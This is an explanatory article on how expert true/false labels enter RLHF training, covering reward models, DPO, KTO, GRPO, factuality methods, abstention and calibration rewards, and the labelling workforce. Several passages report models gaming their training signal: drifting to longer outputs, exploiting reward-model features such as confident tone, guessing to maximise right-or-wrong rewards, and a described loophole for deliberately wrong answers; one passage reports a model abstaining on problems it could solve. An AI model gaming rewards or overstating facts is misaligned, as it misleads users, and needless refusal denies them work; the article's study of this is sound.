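# Expert true/false labels in reinforcement learning from human feedback

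## What is an expert true/false label, and where does it enter training?

An expert true/false label records whether a person chosen for their knowledge of a subject judged a language model's answer, or one claim in it, to be true or false. Language models are the programs that produce text in products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The companies that build them pay physicians, lawyers, mathematicians and many other people to judge what the models write. The companies use these judgements in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. The people who judge the answers are labellers, also called annotators, raters or tutors in papers and job adverts.

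The label records an expert's judgement, which may be wrong. If a cardiologist marks a false claim about heart drugs as true, training will still push the model towards that claim.

### From pre-training to human feedback

In pre-training, the first stage of building a language model, developers take an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet, and adjust the model's internal numbers until it predicts the next word well. The model picks up a lot of knowledge this way, but the procedure does not separate true statements from false ones. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) points out that training a model to match human-written text does not distinguish between inventing a fact and choosing the wrong synonym. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, a plain-language account of the same project, adds that a model trained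 to predict what a person would say may make up facts when it is unsure.

Next comes fine-tuning, a much shorter round of training on selected examples. People write good answers to sample questions, and the model trains to reproduce them. This teaches the model to answer a question instead of merely continuing the text. But good answers are slow to write, and a stack of them contains no information about what is wrong with the model's own attempts. It is far easier, notes Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, to tell a good answer from a bad one than to produce a good one. RLHF takes advantage of that. In its classic form it is a loop:

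1. The model answers a batch of questions, several times each.
2. Labellers judge the answers, usually by picking the better of two or by ranking a handful.
3. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements. It takes in a question and an answer and puts out a single number, the reward.
4. The first model answers many more questions, the reward model scores each answer, and the training program adjusts the first model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

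Then the developers can collect fresh judgements on the adjusted model's answers and go round again.

Reinforcement learning uses a reward model because people are too slow to score every output. Stiennon and colleagues released about 65,000 human comparisons of summaries, but their reinforcement learning went through a million summaries, each of which needed a score. The reward model supplied these scores by estimating what a labeller would have preferred. Its estimates can be wrong because they are based on a limited sample of judgements, and OpenAI found that past a certain point, further training against the reward model made the summaries worse.

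The loop also depends on what the model can already do. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) found in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* that reinforcement learning succeeds only if the starting model already gives the desired answer with high enough probability. A label can strengthen a true answer only if one turns up among the samples.

### True, or only better

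Suppose a parent asks a model whether a nine-year-old with flu can take aspirin for the fever. One answer, which is warm and well organised but wrong, is yes, because aspirin has brought down fevers for more than a century, with advice to give a small dose with food and call a doctor if the fever lasts more than three days. The other answer, which is curt but correct, is no, the child should take paracetamol instead, because aspirin in children with flu is linked to Reye's syndrome, a rare illness that can damage the liver and brain.

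A preference comparison is a judgement that one answer is better than another. A labeller without medical training might well choose the first answer here for its tone and thoroughness, while a paediatrician would presumably choose the second. But the data records the paediatrician's choice only as "second better than first", and the record would be the same if both answers were true and the second were clearer, or if both were false and the second were less dangerous. Lambert notes more generally that the chosen answer is often not correct in any absolute sense, and that in some comparisons every answer is wrong.

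An expert gives each answer its own true/false label. Here, the expert labels the first answer false and the second true, however well or badly they read. Experts can also label single claims, which matters because false answers usually contain some true claims, such as that aspirin brings down fevers.

The true/false label loses information too. It doesn't show which of two true answers would help the parent more, or that one false answer could kill somebody while another only gets a date wrong. It is also harder to give than a preference. Anyone can prefer one paragraph about aspirin to another, but judging whether each is true takes knowledge or research, which is the main reason to pay for experts.

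Both kinds of judgement belong to RLHF in the broad sense. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) trace the modern method to earlier work that relied on relative judgements, but treat RLHF as a wider category that also includes yes/no critiques and numerical scores. They acknowledge that usage varies, and many papers still use "RLHF" to mean preference comparisons alone.

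Here, "trust label" means a mark that an answer may be relied on. The term is not standard in this literature. Its meaning is close to "true" but not identical, because a true answer that leaves out a crucial warning may be unsafe to rely on.

### Three uses of the mark

A developer who holds a stack of true/false labels can put them to work in three places.

The most direct way to use an expert's true/false label is as the reward itself. A true answer gets 1, a false one gets 0, and training raises the average. Training would be very slow if a person had to mark every answer as the model produced it, so developers usually store the expert's verdict in advance and use a program to apply it. People can still take part. In *APTER* (2026), a training method built on criteria grounded in expert knowledge, a judge model scores the answers, and human marks replace or calibrate its scores where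 they exist.

Labels can also be used to train a reward model, which then predicts "true" or "false" for answers that no expert has seen. A few thousand expert judgements can then be used to score a very large number of answers. However, the reward model may learn to rely on features that tend to accompany true answers in the sample, such as a confident tone or a citation.

The developer can instead keep the labels out of training and use them to test the finished model. Labels used this way measure how often the model is right but don't change it. So when a company reports that physicians reviewed its model's answers, it matters a good deal whether it used their labels in the reward or only in testing.

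### The early systems, 2020 to 2022

Researchers first used human feedback of this kind on simulated robots and Atari games. The 2020 summarisation project did much to establish it for language. Labellers compared pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. They preferred the summaries of a small model trained on this feedback to human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times its size that had only learned from examples. In the evaluation, labellers scored accuracy and three other qualities from 1 to 7. Accuracy meant that the statements in the summary also appeared in the post, so a faithful summary of a false post would have scored full marks for it. Labellers also tended to prefer longer summaries, and the models drifted to the maximum length allowed, although nobody had asked for longer summaries.

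*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) came closer to a judgement of truth. It gave OpenAI's GPT-3 a text-only web browser and trained it to answer questions with references. In a long procedure, labellers rated how trustworthy each reference was, marked how well each claim in the answer was supported, and then said which of two answers was more useful overall. The trustworthiness rating is probably the nearest thing to a trust label in the early work, but only the final comparison went into training. When the researchers had the reward model predict some of the other marks as well, it did not get significantly better at predicting preferences. For most of the project, labellers could skip everything except the final comparison 90% of the time.

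Nakano and colleagues also did not ask labellers to find out whether a claim was true. They asked only whether a reliable reference supported it or it was common knowledge, because they thought independent research would be too difficult and subjective. Their model, WebGPT, still gave true answers to 75% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, and beat GPT-3. This may be partly because the search engine filters out unreliable pages before the model sees them.

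InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, was one of two systems that followed in March 2022. It applied the full sequence of fine-tuning, reward model and reinforcement learning to everyday requests from OpenAI's customers. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe hiring about 40 contractors, who wrote example answers and ranked four to nine model answers at a time. The contractors also marked yes or no for "hallucination", meaning made-up information, but the researchers used these labels for measurement and trained the reward model on the rankings. On tasks where everything in the answer should come from a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Training on preferences had evidently improved truthfulness somewhat without a true/false reward. The researchers acknowledged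 a tension in asking labellers to put helpfulness first when producing training data but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation.

DeepMind used yes/no factual marks to train GopherCite, a model that backs each answer with a word-for-word quotation from a web page (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022, *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*). Raters marked whether the answer was a plausible reply and whether the quotation supported it. An answer counted as supported only if the evidence was "sufficient to convince you that the whole answer is true" and the rater did not know the answer to be false. The researchers fine-tuned the model only on answers marked both plausible and supported, trained the reward model to predict both marks alongside the usual preferences, and reported the share of finished answers that met both criteria. That share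 was 80% on a set of factual questions and 67% on a set that called for explanations.

GopherCite, however, showed no improvement on TruthfulQA. Menick and colleagues explain that a "supported" mark does not distinguish what is true from what a document says, possibly about a fictional world. This result is useful for understanding true/false labels because the raters were careful and the definition was strict, yet the model got better at giving supported answers, which are not necessarily true.

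The labellers in these four projects were contractors, many of them well educated. The researchers selected and monitored them mainly for careful work and agreement with the research team, and did not match them to subjects they specialised in.

### Answer keys, rubrics and AI graders

In early systems, a person reviewed the model's own answers. By 2026, an expert often wrote down in advance what a good answer must contain, and a program or another model graded the answers. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) lists RLHF, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and reinforcement learning with rubrics as three families of training.

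Verifiable rewards rely on an answer key, the stored answer that counts as correct. A grader compares the model's answer with the key and gives the reward. The grader can be a simple program or a language model. This works best for mathematics and programming. It would also work for the aspirin question, with "no" as the key, and the well-written answer would get no reward. The grader only checks whether the answer agrees with the key, so a "verifiable" reward can still be wrong, because a person may have made a mistake in the key.

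For questions without one short answer, developers use a rubric, a list of criteria that a grader checks one by one. *Beyond Score Prediction* (2026) describes the usual form, in which each criterion has a weight and an AI judge decides, yes or no, whether the answer meets it. Only some of the criteria concern truth. For the aspirin question, an expert might award 5 points for ruling out aspirin, 2 for naming Reye's syndrome, 2 for suggesting a safer medicine and 1 for explaining when to call a doctor. The curt answer gets 9 out of 10 and the charming one gets 1. The expert chooses these weights, and a rubric that gave most of its points to reassurance and clear advice would reverse the result.

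AI graders make yes/no criteria cheap to apply. *Autorubric* (2026) trained a model on prompts with about seven expert-curated yes/no criteria each, and the AI judge cost roughly $12 for the whole run of 50 training steps. WebGPT's roughly 21,500 human comparisons took about ten minutes each, or around 3,600 hours in total. The tasks are too different for a fair price comparison, but AI grading is clearly cheaper. Writing the criteria is still expensive, and *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the cost of expert-written rubrics for medical questions as prohibitive.

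One response is to have a model write the rubrics used in training and use expert-written rubrics only for testing. *Rubricon* (2026) trained a model on 1,204 prompts from HealthBench, a collection of health questions, with rewards based on machine-generated rubrics. It then tested the model on 500 other prompts using rubrics written by experts. At every checkpoint, the model scored higher than one trained with a rival generator's rubrics. However, the same AI grader was used in training and testing, so some of the gain could come from the model adapting to that grader.

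Developers still use human labels. Lambert describes professional workforces that produce preference data for the best-known models, and contracts in which a modest order costs around half a million dollars. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) cites technical reports from developers including DeepSeek and Xiaomi as signs that rubrics and automatic checks also matter in large-scale training. According to Lambert, the exact balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown.

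## How does a mark of true or false change a model?

A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer to a question. These probabilities depend on billions of adjustable numbers inside the model. A true/false label changes the model through a formula called a loss, which combines the labels and the model's current probabilities into a single number. The training program adjusts the internal numbers slightly in whatever direction lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times. Developers can choose from several losses, and the same labels can produce quite different models depending on the choice.

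### A reward model fitted to single marks

Suppose paediatricians have marked a few thousand answers about children's medicines as true or false. The reward model gives each answer a score s, which can be any number. The logistic function, σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), turns the score into a probability f between 0 and 1. A score of 0 becomes 0.5, a score of 2 becomes 0.88 and a score of −2 becomes 0.12. The loss for one answer is then:

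- −log f, if the label is "true"
- −log(1 − f), if the label is "false"

This is the logistic loss, often called binary cross-entropy in machine-learning papers. Say the reward model gives the charming answer that recommends aspirin a 0.9 probability of being true. The paediatrician labels it "false", so the loss is 2.30, whereas a "true" label would give a loss of 0.11. The push on the score equals the gap between f and the label (1 for true, 0 for false), so it is 0.9 for a "false" label and 0.1 for a "true" one. The reward model therefore changes most when it confidently predicts the opposite of the label, even if the label is wrong.

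The loss over many similar answers is lowest when f equals the share that experts marked true. If they mark 70% of a certain kind of answer true, the best output is 0.7. So the reward model estimates how often experts would mark such answers true, which can differ from how often the answers are true.

These estimates can be unreliable on subjects the labels didn't cover. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) used the logistic loss to fit a classifier to "correct" and "incorrect" marks on a model's answers to mathematics problems. The marks came from comparison with stored answers, and the researchers wanted confidence estimates rather than rewards, but the method is the same. On mathematics, the classifier scored a right answer above a wrong one about 78% of the time. On other kinds of question the figure was 55%, where chance would give 50%. A reward model trained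 on paediatricians' labels would probably show a similar drop on tax questions.

### Pairs of one true and one false answer

The classic RLHF reward model learns from comparisons. A developer with true/false labels can get comparisons out of them by pairing a true answer with a false answer to the same question and treating the true one as the winner. The usual loss comes from the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 method for turning the results of paired contests into ratings. If r is the reward that the reward model gives an answer, then:

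- probability that the true answer wins = σ(r(true) − r(false))
- loss = −log σ(r(true) − r(false))

If the true answer has a reward of 3 and the false answer has a reward of 1, the true answer is preferred with probability 0.88. The probability is the same for rewards of −1 and −3, because it depends only on the difference between them. Converting true/false labels into pairs therefore discards their most distinctive information, which is an assessment of each answer on its own. It can also leave labels unused, because a question whose answers are all true or all false yields no pairs.

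Once the reward model exists, reinforcement learning raises the average reward minus a penalty, β × KL. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, normally the same model before this stage of training. β sets the strength of the penalty. Without it, the model may drift into producing poor text that the reward model scores highly.

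Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which came out in 2023, does without the separate reward model. For each answer, take its probability under the model now and divide it by its probability under the reference model. Call this ratio the answer's growth. Then:

- loss = −log σ(β × [log growth(true) − log growth(false)])

At the start of training, both growths are 1, so the bracket is 0 and the loss is 0.693. If training then doubles the probability of the true answer about aspirin and halves that of the false one, the loss falls to 0.626 when β is 0.1.

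DPO is popular because it is simple and stable, and the model does not have to write new answers during training. But the loss depends only on how much the true answer's probability changes relative to the false one's. If the true answer becomes half as likely and the false one a tenth as likely, the loss is 0.616, which is lower than in the example where the true answer became twice as likely. The probability that both answers lose shifts to other answers, which may include ones that nobody has labelled.

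### KTO, which takes marks one at a time

An expert who marks single answers produces data that doesn't come in pairs. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, designed a loss for this case. The name stands for Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, after the two psychologists whose prospect theory describes how people judge gains and losses against a reference point. KTO needs only a mark of "desirable" or "undesirable" for each answer. It uses log growth, as DPO does, and compares it with z, an estimate of how far the model as a whole has drifted from the reference model. With the default settings:

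- loss for a desirable answer = 1 − σ(β × [log growth − z])
- loss for an undesirable answer = 1 − σ(β × [z − log growth])

Training lowers the loss on an answer marked true only if it raises the answer's probability by more than the model's general drift. According to Ethayarajh and colleagues, the model therefore can't improve through blunt changes and has to learn exactly what makes an answer desirable. The developer can make up for a shortage of true or false marks by adjusting the weight given to each kind.

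KTO matched or beat DPO in experiments on models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters. On a set of school mathematics problems, replacing DPO with KTO raised a model's score from 40.0 to 53.5. KTO also beat DPO on a 7-billion-parameter model after the researchers discarded 90% of the desirable examples, kept all the undesirable ones and reweighted the examples to compensate. That would be useful to a developer whose experts mark far more answers false than true. However, most of the marks in these experiments were not judgements of truth. They came from splitting up preference comparisons, with the winner counted as desirable and the loser as undesirable. *MR-Align* (2025) has since used KTO's single-answer marks to train models that reason before they answer to be more factual.

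*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) shows that KTO is a variant of logistic regression, the method behind the logistic loss above. The two differ most when a label looks wrong. Suppose an answer marked true has a score of −4 on the logistic scale, which means the model rates it as almost certainly bad. The push is 0.98 out of a possible 1 under the logistic loss, while under KTO it is proportional to σ × (1 − σ), which at −4 is 0.018, about a fourteenth of its maximum. Ethayarajh and colleagues point out that this protects the model from some mislabelled examples. However, a correct label may also have almost no effect under KTO if the model gives a true answer a low score, and those are presumably some of the labels for which a developer most wants an expert.

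### Answer keys, graders and GRPO

When a grader checks answers against a key, a match earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0. Deciding whether an answer matches can be hard. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about how many times the singer Lizzo has won the Grammy for Album of the Year. The key states that she has never won but has had two nominations, and the model answered 0. A program that looks for matching text would mark this answer false, but the language model that served as grader marked it true. Such a grader follows written instructions, which in this case included assuming that the key is always correct.

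The rewards still have to change the model. One widely used method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which came from the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2024. The model answers each question several times, and the training program compares each answer's reward with the rest of its group. The result is the answer's advantage:

- advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

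If the grader marks three of eight answers to the aspirin question true and five false, the average reward is 3/8, or 0.375. The standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards spread, is √(0.375 × 0.625), or 0.484. Each true answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.375) / 0.484 = +1.29, and each false answer gets (0 − 0.375) / 0.484 = −0.77. Training then makes the true answers more likely and the false ones less likely, in proportion to their advantages.

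Because each answer is compared with the others in its group, an answer with the rarer mark has a stronger effect on the model. If only one of the eight answers is true, its advantage is +2.65 and each false answer gets −0.38. If seven are true, each gets +0.38 and the false answer gets −2.65. If all eight get the same mark, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Scoring a false answer 0 or −1 gives the same advantages, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. As long as there are only two marks, a developer therefore can't make a GRPO model more cautious just by raising the penalty for false answers.

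Every word piece in an answer gets the answer's advantage. If a false answer correctly explains what Reye's syndrome is but then recommends aspirin, training makes both the correct explanation and the bad advice less likely. Over many groups, the effect on correct explanations partly evens out because they also appear in true answers. A KL penalty, like the one in classic RLHF, and clipping keep the steps small. Clipping removes the benefit of changing a word piece's probability by more than a set proportion in one round. Wei and colleagues set this limit at 20%.

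### Long answers

A single mark suits a short answer, but a biography of a cellist may contain thirty claims, four of them false. Marking the whole biography false would be accurate but not very useful for training the model. So developers split a long answer into separate claims, get a mark for each, and combine the marks into a score.

People can do this only slowly. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, cite an earlier project in which professional fact-checkers took about nine minutes per machine-written biography, and 505 biographies cost around $2,000. Their own method, FactTune, replaced the fact-checkers with programs. It built its training data in four steps:

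1. A small Llama model wrote ten short biographies of each of 296 well-known people, and six answers to each of six questions about 150 medical conditions.
2. GPT-3.5 split each text into single claims, such as "Yo-Yo Ma was born in 1951".
3. A second small model checked each claim against the relevant Wikipedia article. The text's score was the share of its claims that the article supported.
4. For every two texts written for the same request, the one with the higher score became the winner. Ten biographies give 45 pairs, so 296 people give about 13,300, before dropping ties.

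DPO then trained the model on the pairs. In a variation without Wikipedia, GPT-3.5 turned each claim into a question, and the model answered it 20 times. The claim's score was the share of answers that matched the most common one. This score uses the model's consistency as a stand-in for truth.

Tian and colleagues compared the Wikipedia version with Llama 2 Chat, a model of the same size trained with ordinary RLHF. The share of claims that were wrong fell by 58% in biographies, from about 25% to 10.5%, and by 40% in medical answers, from about 36% to 22%. Some of the gain in biographies came from making fewer claims, as wrong claims fell from 6.4 to 2.0 per text but right ones also fell, from 19.0 to 17.1. In medical answers, the number of right claims rose. Because the automatic checker had scored both the training and the test, the researchers also hired people to check facts for an older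 Llama model. These checkers rated 85% of its biography claims correct after the training, against 58% for a version that had only learned to imitate sample texts. The improvement was therefore real, though the study dates from 2023 and the models were small.

Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) found in *FLAME* that training a model on more accurate examples can make it less accurate. They had one version of a Llama model write biographies, and 39% of its facts were right when it worked unaided, compared with 55% when it used retrieved documents. They then used DPO to make the unaided model prefer the document-assisted biographies to its own, and its accuracy fell to 23.5%. When they built the pairs entirely from the model's own biographies, as FactTune does, its accuracy was 41.6%. Their explanation is that the document-assisted biographies were full of facts the model had never learned, so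 training on them taught it to produce specific-sounding details whether it knew them or not. A correct label on an answer from another source, including an answer written by an expert, can apparently do harm if the model lacks the knowledge behind it.

Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2025) describe a successor to FactTune in *Improving Model Factuality with Fine-grained Critique-based Evaluator*. They trained a checker called FENCE on public collections of human judgements to mark each claim as supported, contradicted or unverified and explain why. When FENCE finds a false claim, the method prompts the model to judge, without any documents, whether the claim is true. If the model outputs "unknown", the method deletes the claim, and otherwise it corrects it. The best of the original and revised answers then become the preferred answers in DPO pairs.

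With Llama 3 8B, the share of facts in biographies that were correct rose from 51% to 65.4%, compared with 58.5% for FactTune. Giving FactTune the FENCE checker accounted for about 2.4 points of that difference, and revising the answers accounted for the rest. Deleting unfamiliar facts instead of correcting them added only about one point, so the effect in *FLAME*, where every winner came from outside the model, may be an extreme case. The training worked even though FENCE's accuracy was about 75% on a standard set of human-labelled claims, with supported and unsupported claims weighted equally.

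*EvidenceRL* (Tamo, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses GRPO instead of DPO pairs to train models for medicine and law. The medical training used 3,700 intensive-care cases, with the correct diagnoses taken from cardiac codes in hospital records. The reward gives up to 1 point for valid formatting, 1 for agreement with the recorded diagnoses and 2 for reasoning that the evidence supports. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, a score combining how many diagnoses it got right and how many it missed rose from 37.0 to 54.5 out of 100. The share of its diagnoses that were both correct and supported by the evidence rose from 31.8% to 61.6%.

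The weights give 3 points to a wrong diagnosis with fully supported reasoning and 2 points to a correct diagnosis that the evidence seems to contradict. The researchers chose these weights because supported reasoning was their main aim, but the choice repeats the gap between support and truth that GopherCite showed. The program that scored support in training also scored it in testing, so the rise in correct diagnoses, which a separate judge model assessed, is the stronger result.

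### Why a two-way mark rewards guessing

When asked about obscure people, FENCE-trained models more often replied that they weren't familiar with the person, which is usually what a reader would want. But abstention (answering "I don't know") fits badly into a system with two marks, because it doesn't match the key and so gets 0, like a falsehood.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) make this central to their account of why models state made-up facts. The first part of their argument concerns pre-training. They prove that a model produces errors at, roughly, at least twice the rate at which it would misjudge whether a statement is valid. Some facts, such as birthdays, have no pattern from which anyone could work them out. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, we should expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.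 Such errors arise even if the training text contains no mistakes.

The second part explains why later training doesn't remove them. Suppose the model has a probability p of getting a question right. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong answer or an abstention scores 0, a guess scores p on average, so guessing beats abstaining for any p above 0. A student taking an exam with no penalty for wrong answers should likewise answer every question. Kalai and colleagues asked one model for the first author's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates.

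*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) mainly criticizes public tests of language models rather than training rewards. Nine of the ten popular tests it examined marked answers right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". Developers want high scores on these tests, so they have a reason to build models that guess. Right-or-wrong marks favor guessing in the same way when they are used as a training reward, because a guess may earn credit and "I don't know" earns none. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) extends this criticism to reward models.

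The proof is short and hard to dispute, but it shows only what would maximise a score. It doesn't establish how closely real models approach that maximum, or how much of their error comes from this cause. Training on human feedback can also reduce falsehoods overall, as it did with InstructGPT, so the claim is only that right-or-wrong marking works against further progress.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question and deducting t / (1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A guess with probability p of being right then earns p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t) points on average, which is above zero only if p is greater than t. A threshold of 50% means a penalty of 1 point, 75% means 3 points (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3) and 90% means 9. They want the threshold stated because otherwise no single way of answering is best. For example, a model that answers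 at 60% confidence would do well if the penalty were small but badly if it were large.

### A third mark for "I don't know"

*TruthRL* tests a version of this idea in training. Its reward is +1 for a true answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a false answer. A guess with probability p of being right gets an average reward of p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, which exceeds the 0 for abstaining only when p is above 50%. This matches a threshold of 50% in the scheme above.

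Under GRPO the third mark interacts with the rest of the group. These are the advantages for groups of eight that contain one abstention:

| Group of eight | Reward | True answers | "I don't know" | False answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 true, 4 false | two-way | +1.29 | −0.77 | −0.77 |
| 3 true, 4 false | three-way | +1.21 | +0.13 | −0.94 |
| 5 true, 2 false | two-way | +0.77 | −1.29 | −1.29 |
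| 5 true, 2 false | three-way | +0.73 | −0.44 | −1.60 |
| 0 true, 7 false | two-way | none | 0 | 0 |
| 0 true, 7 false | three-way | none | +2.65 | −0.38 |

With two marks, training makes an abstention less likely when the group contains a true answer and leaves its likelihood unchanged otherwise, so training should gradually eliminate abstentions. With three marks, training makes an abstention more likely when false answers outnumber true ones and less likely when true answers outnumber false ones. The model learns to abstain on questions it usually gets wrong and to keep answering those it usually gets right.

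Wei and colleagues trained Llama and Qwen models on CRAG, a set of factual questions that come with web pages, some of them irrelevant. A larger Llama model graded the answers. Here are the results for Llama 3.1 8B on new questions from CRAG, with access to the web pages:

| Training | True | False | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the standard model | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Two-way reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
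| Three-way reward | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

As the table of advantages suggests, the two-way reward nearly eliminated abstention. It also produced the most true answers. The three-way reward lowered the share of true answers by 3.7 points and halved the false ones. Across four sets of questions, three of which the model had not trained on, the drop in true answers was larger, from 52.2% to 44.4%, while false answers fell from 47.7% to 18.8%. Whether this is a good trade depends on the use. It surely is for someone asking about aspirin for a child, but not for someone playing a pub quiz.

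The researchers' main measure is the share of true answers minus the share of false ones. This is the same as the training reward, so the three-way reward unsurprisingly does best on it. The result on hard questions is more convincing. On questions that almost no method could answer, the two-way model was wrong nearly every time, while the three-way model abstained on 84.5% and was wrong on the rest. The result also held when models from two other developers replaced the Llama grader in testing.

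The method is sensitive to the reward for abstaining and to the choice of grader. Giving abstention +0.5 instead of 0 raised abstentions to 33.7% of answers and reduced true answers to about 50%. Giving it −0.5 raised false answers to 26.9%. When a simple rule-based grader replaced the language-model grader in training, the model abstained on almost everything, and none of its remaining answers were right. The likely reason is that strict rules mark many correct answers false because of their wording, as in the Lizzo example, so most attempts earn −1 and "I don't know" becomes the best policy.

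The training method also mattered. DPO with "I don't know" as the preferred answer to questions that the model had failed in 256 attempts left the rate of false answers on CRAG at 43.7%, about where it started. Repeating DPO with fresh answers lowered the rate to 29.5% by the third round, but it rose again in the fourth. GRPO reached 19.4%. R-Tuning, which simply trains the model to imitate "I don't know" on questions it can't answer, made the model abstain on 91% of school mathematics problems, although the original model could solve 83% of them. These problems were not in its training data. The model trained with the three-way reward solved 84.6%.

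### Scoring stated confidence

The three-way reward fixes the threshold at 50% for every question. That seems too low for aspirin and Reye's syndrome, where a model that is 55% sure should keep quiet. An alternative is to have the model state how confident it is and to score the statement. Damani and colleagues call their version reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and the reward is:

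- for a correct answer: 1 − (1 − q)²
- for a wrong answer: −q²

The squared term is the Brier score, which weather forecasters have used since 1950 to judge statements such as "70% chance of rain". With full confidence, a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns −1. At 50% confidence, a correct answer earns 0.75 and a wrong one −0.25. A wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0.

The model's average reward is highest when q equals p, its true chance of being right. That reward is p − p(1 − p), or p². Since p² rises with p, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct. Damani and colleagues prove both properties, so in theory the model gains nothing by overstating or understating its confidence.

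The Brier score's limits of 0 and 1 matter. The logistic loss also rewards honest probabilities, but its penalty can grow without limit. If it replaced the Brier score here, an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69, or about −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would earn 0. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes this as a loophole that would let a model avoid the accuracy requirement. Under the Brier score, the 50% answer earns 0.25, which is more than the 0 for the deliberately wrong answer.

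For their main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so that the model often had good reason to be unsure. The model got 63.0% of new questions right when trained with the ordinary right-or-wrong reward and 62.1% when trained with RLCR. They also measured calibration error by grouping answers by stated confidence and averaging the gap between that confidence and the share that were right. The error was 0.37 with the ordinary reward and 0.03 with RLCR. On mathematics it fell from 0.26 to 0.10, again with almost no loss of accuracy.

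Results were weaker on unfamiliar material. Across six other sets of questions, the RLCR model's calibration error was 0.21, much lower than the 0.46 of the model trained with the ordinary reward or the 0.40 of the model before either kind of training. But a reader who took its confidence figures literally would still often be misled, and it sometimes gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other. Asking the ordinary model to reason about its uncertainty before stating a confidence helped only a little, which suggests that most of the improvement came from RLCR's reward.

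Wei and colleagues object that a model trained this way always answers, so however accurate its confidence figures, it will still produce falsehoods about things it doesn't know, with low figures attached. This is a fair point about readers who ignore the figures. But a developer can hide every answer below a chosen confidence, and can set that threshold at 95% for children's medicines and 40% for film trivia without retraining the model. This works only if the confidence figures are accurate on the questions people actually ask, and the results on unfamiliar material suggest that they aren't yet accurate enough for medicine.

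## Who makes the labels, and by what rules?

These losses and rewards don't depend on who made the labels, so a contractor's guess changes the model as much as a paediatrician's considered judgement. The choice of labellers and the rules they follow therefore matter a lot, but AI companies keep most of this private. Outsiders rely on research papers, leaked documents and labellers who have talked to journalists.

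Suppose a model's reply to the parent of the nine-year-old with flu includes the claim "Children should never take aspirin". Putting the various accounts together, the claim would probably reach the training set in something like this way:

1. A labelling company assigns the claim to a labeller, ideally a doctor.
2. The labeller reads the project's guidelines, which may include a list of permitted websites.
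3. The labeller marks the claim true or false within a time limit.
4. The company mixes in some items to which it already has the answers, without telling the labeller which they are.
5. A second labeller reviews the work.
6. If the two disagree, a senior reviewer or a panel decides. This is called adjudication.
7. The company exports the final mark to the AI developer, which uses it in training or testing.

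The claim is nearly right. Doctors warn against aspirin for children with flu, but they prescribe it for Kawasaki disease, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels. A paediatric cardiologist would probably mark the claim false, while many careful labellers would mark it true.

### The workforce

AI developers hire many of their labellers through other companies, such as Surge AI, Scale AI and Mercor. According to Contrary Research, which profiles companies for investors, Surge draws on more than 1 million labellers and subject experts. In September 2026, *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026), an investigation for the news site 404 Media, revealed that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and to rate and critique the replies. Much of the work Cox describes concerns the model's manner more than the truth of its replies, such as getting it to flatter users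 less. Anthropic told Cox that it also uses human review. The following week, *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reported that OpenAI's various projects can include more than ten thousand contractors.

These people vary in expertise. Mercor calls its contractors experts and told Cox that it hires them for their expertise and judgement. But a writer for The Spinoff, a New Zealand magazine, joined an "advanced generalists program" in 2025 after answering a LinkedIn message aimed at postgraduates. The writer had to prove their identity, read long documents about rating answers for accuracy, style and safety, and take an online assessment. This onboarding took seven or eight hours and paid US$350, or about $45 an hour.

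Other labellers earn far less. In AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, individual workers on Outlier, Scale AI's platform, estimated that, counting unpaid work, they earned around $4 an hour in Portugal, under $5 in the United States and $7 in Germany. Pay that low would give labellers an obvious reason to hurry.

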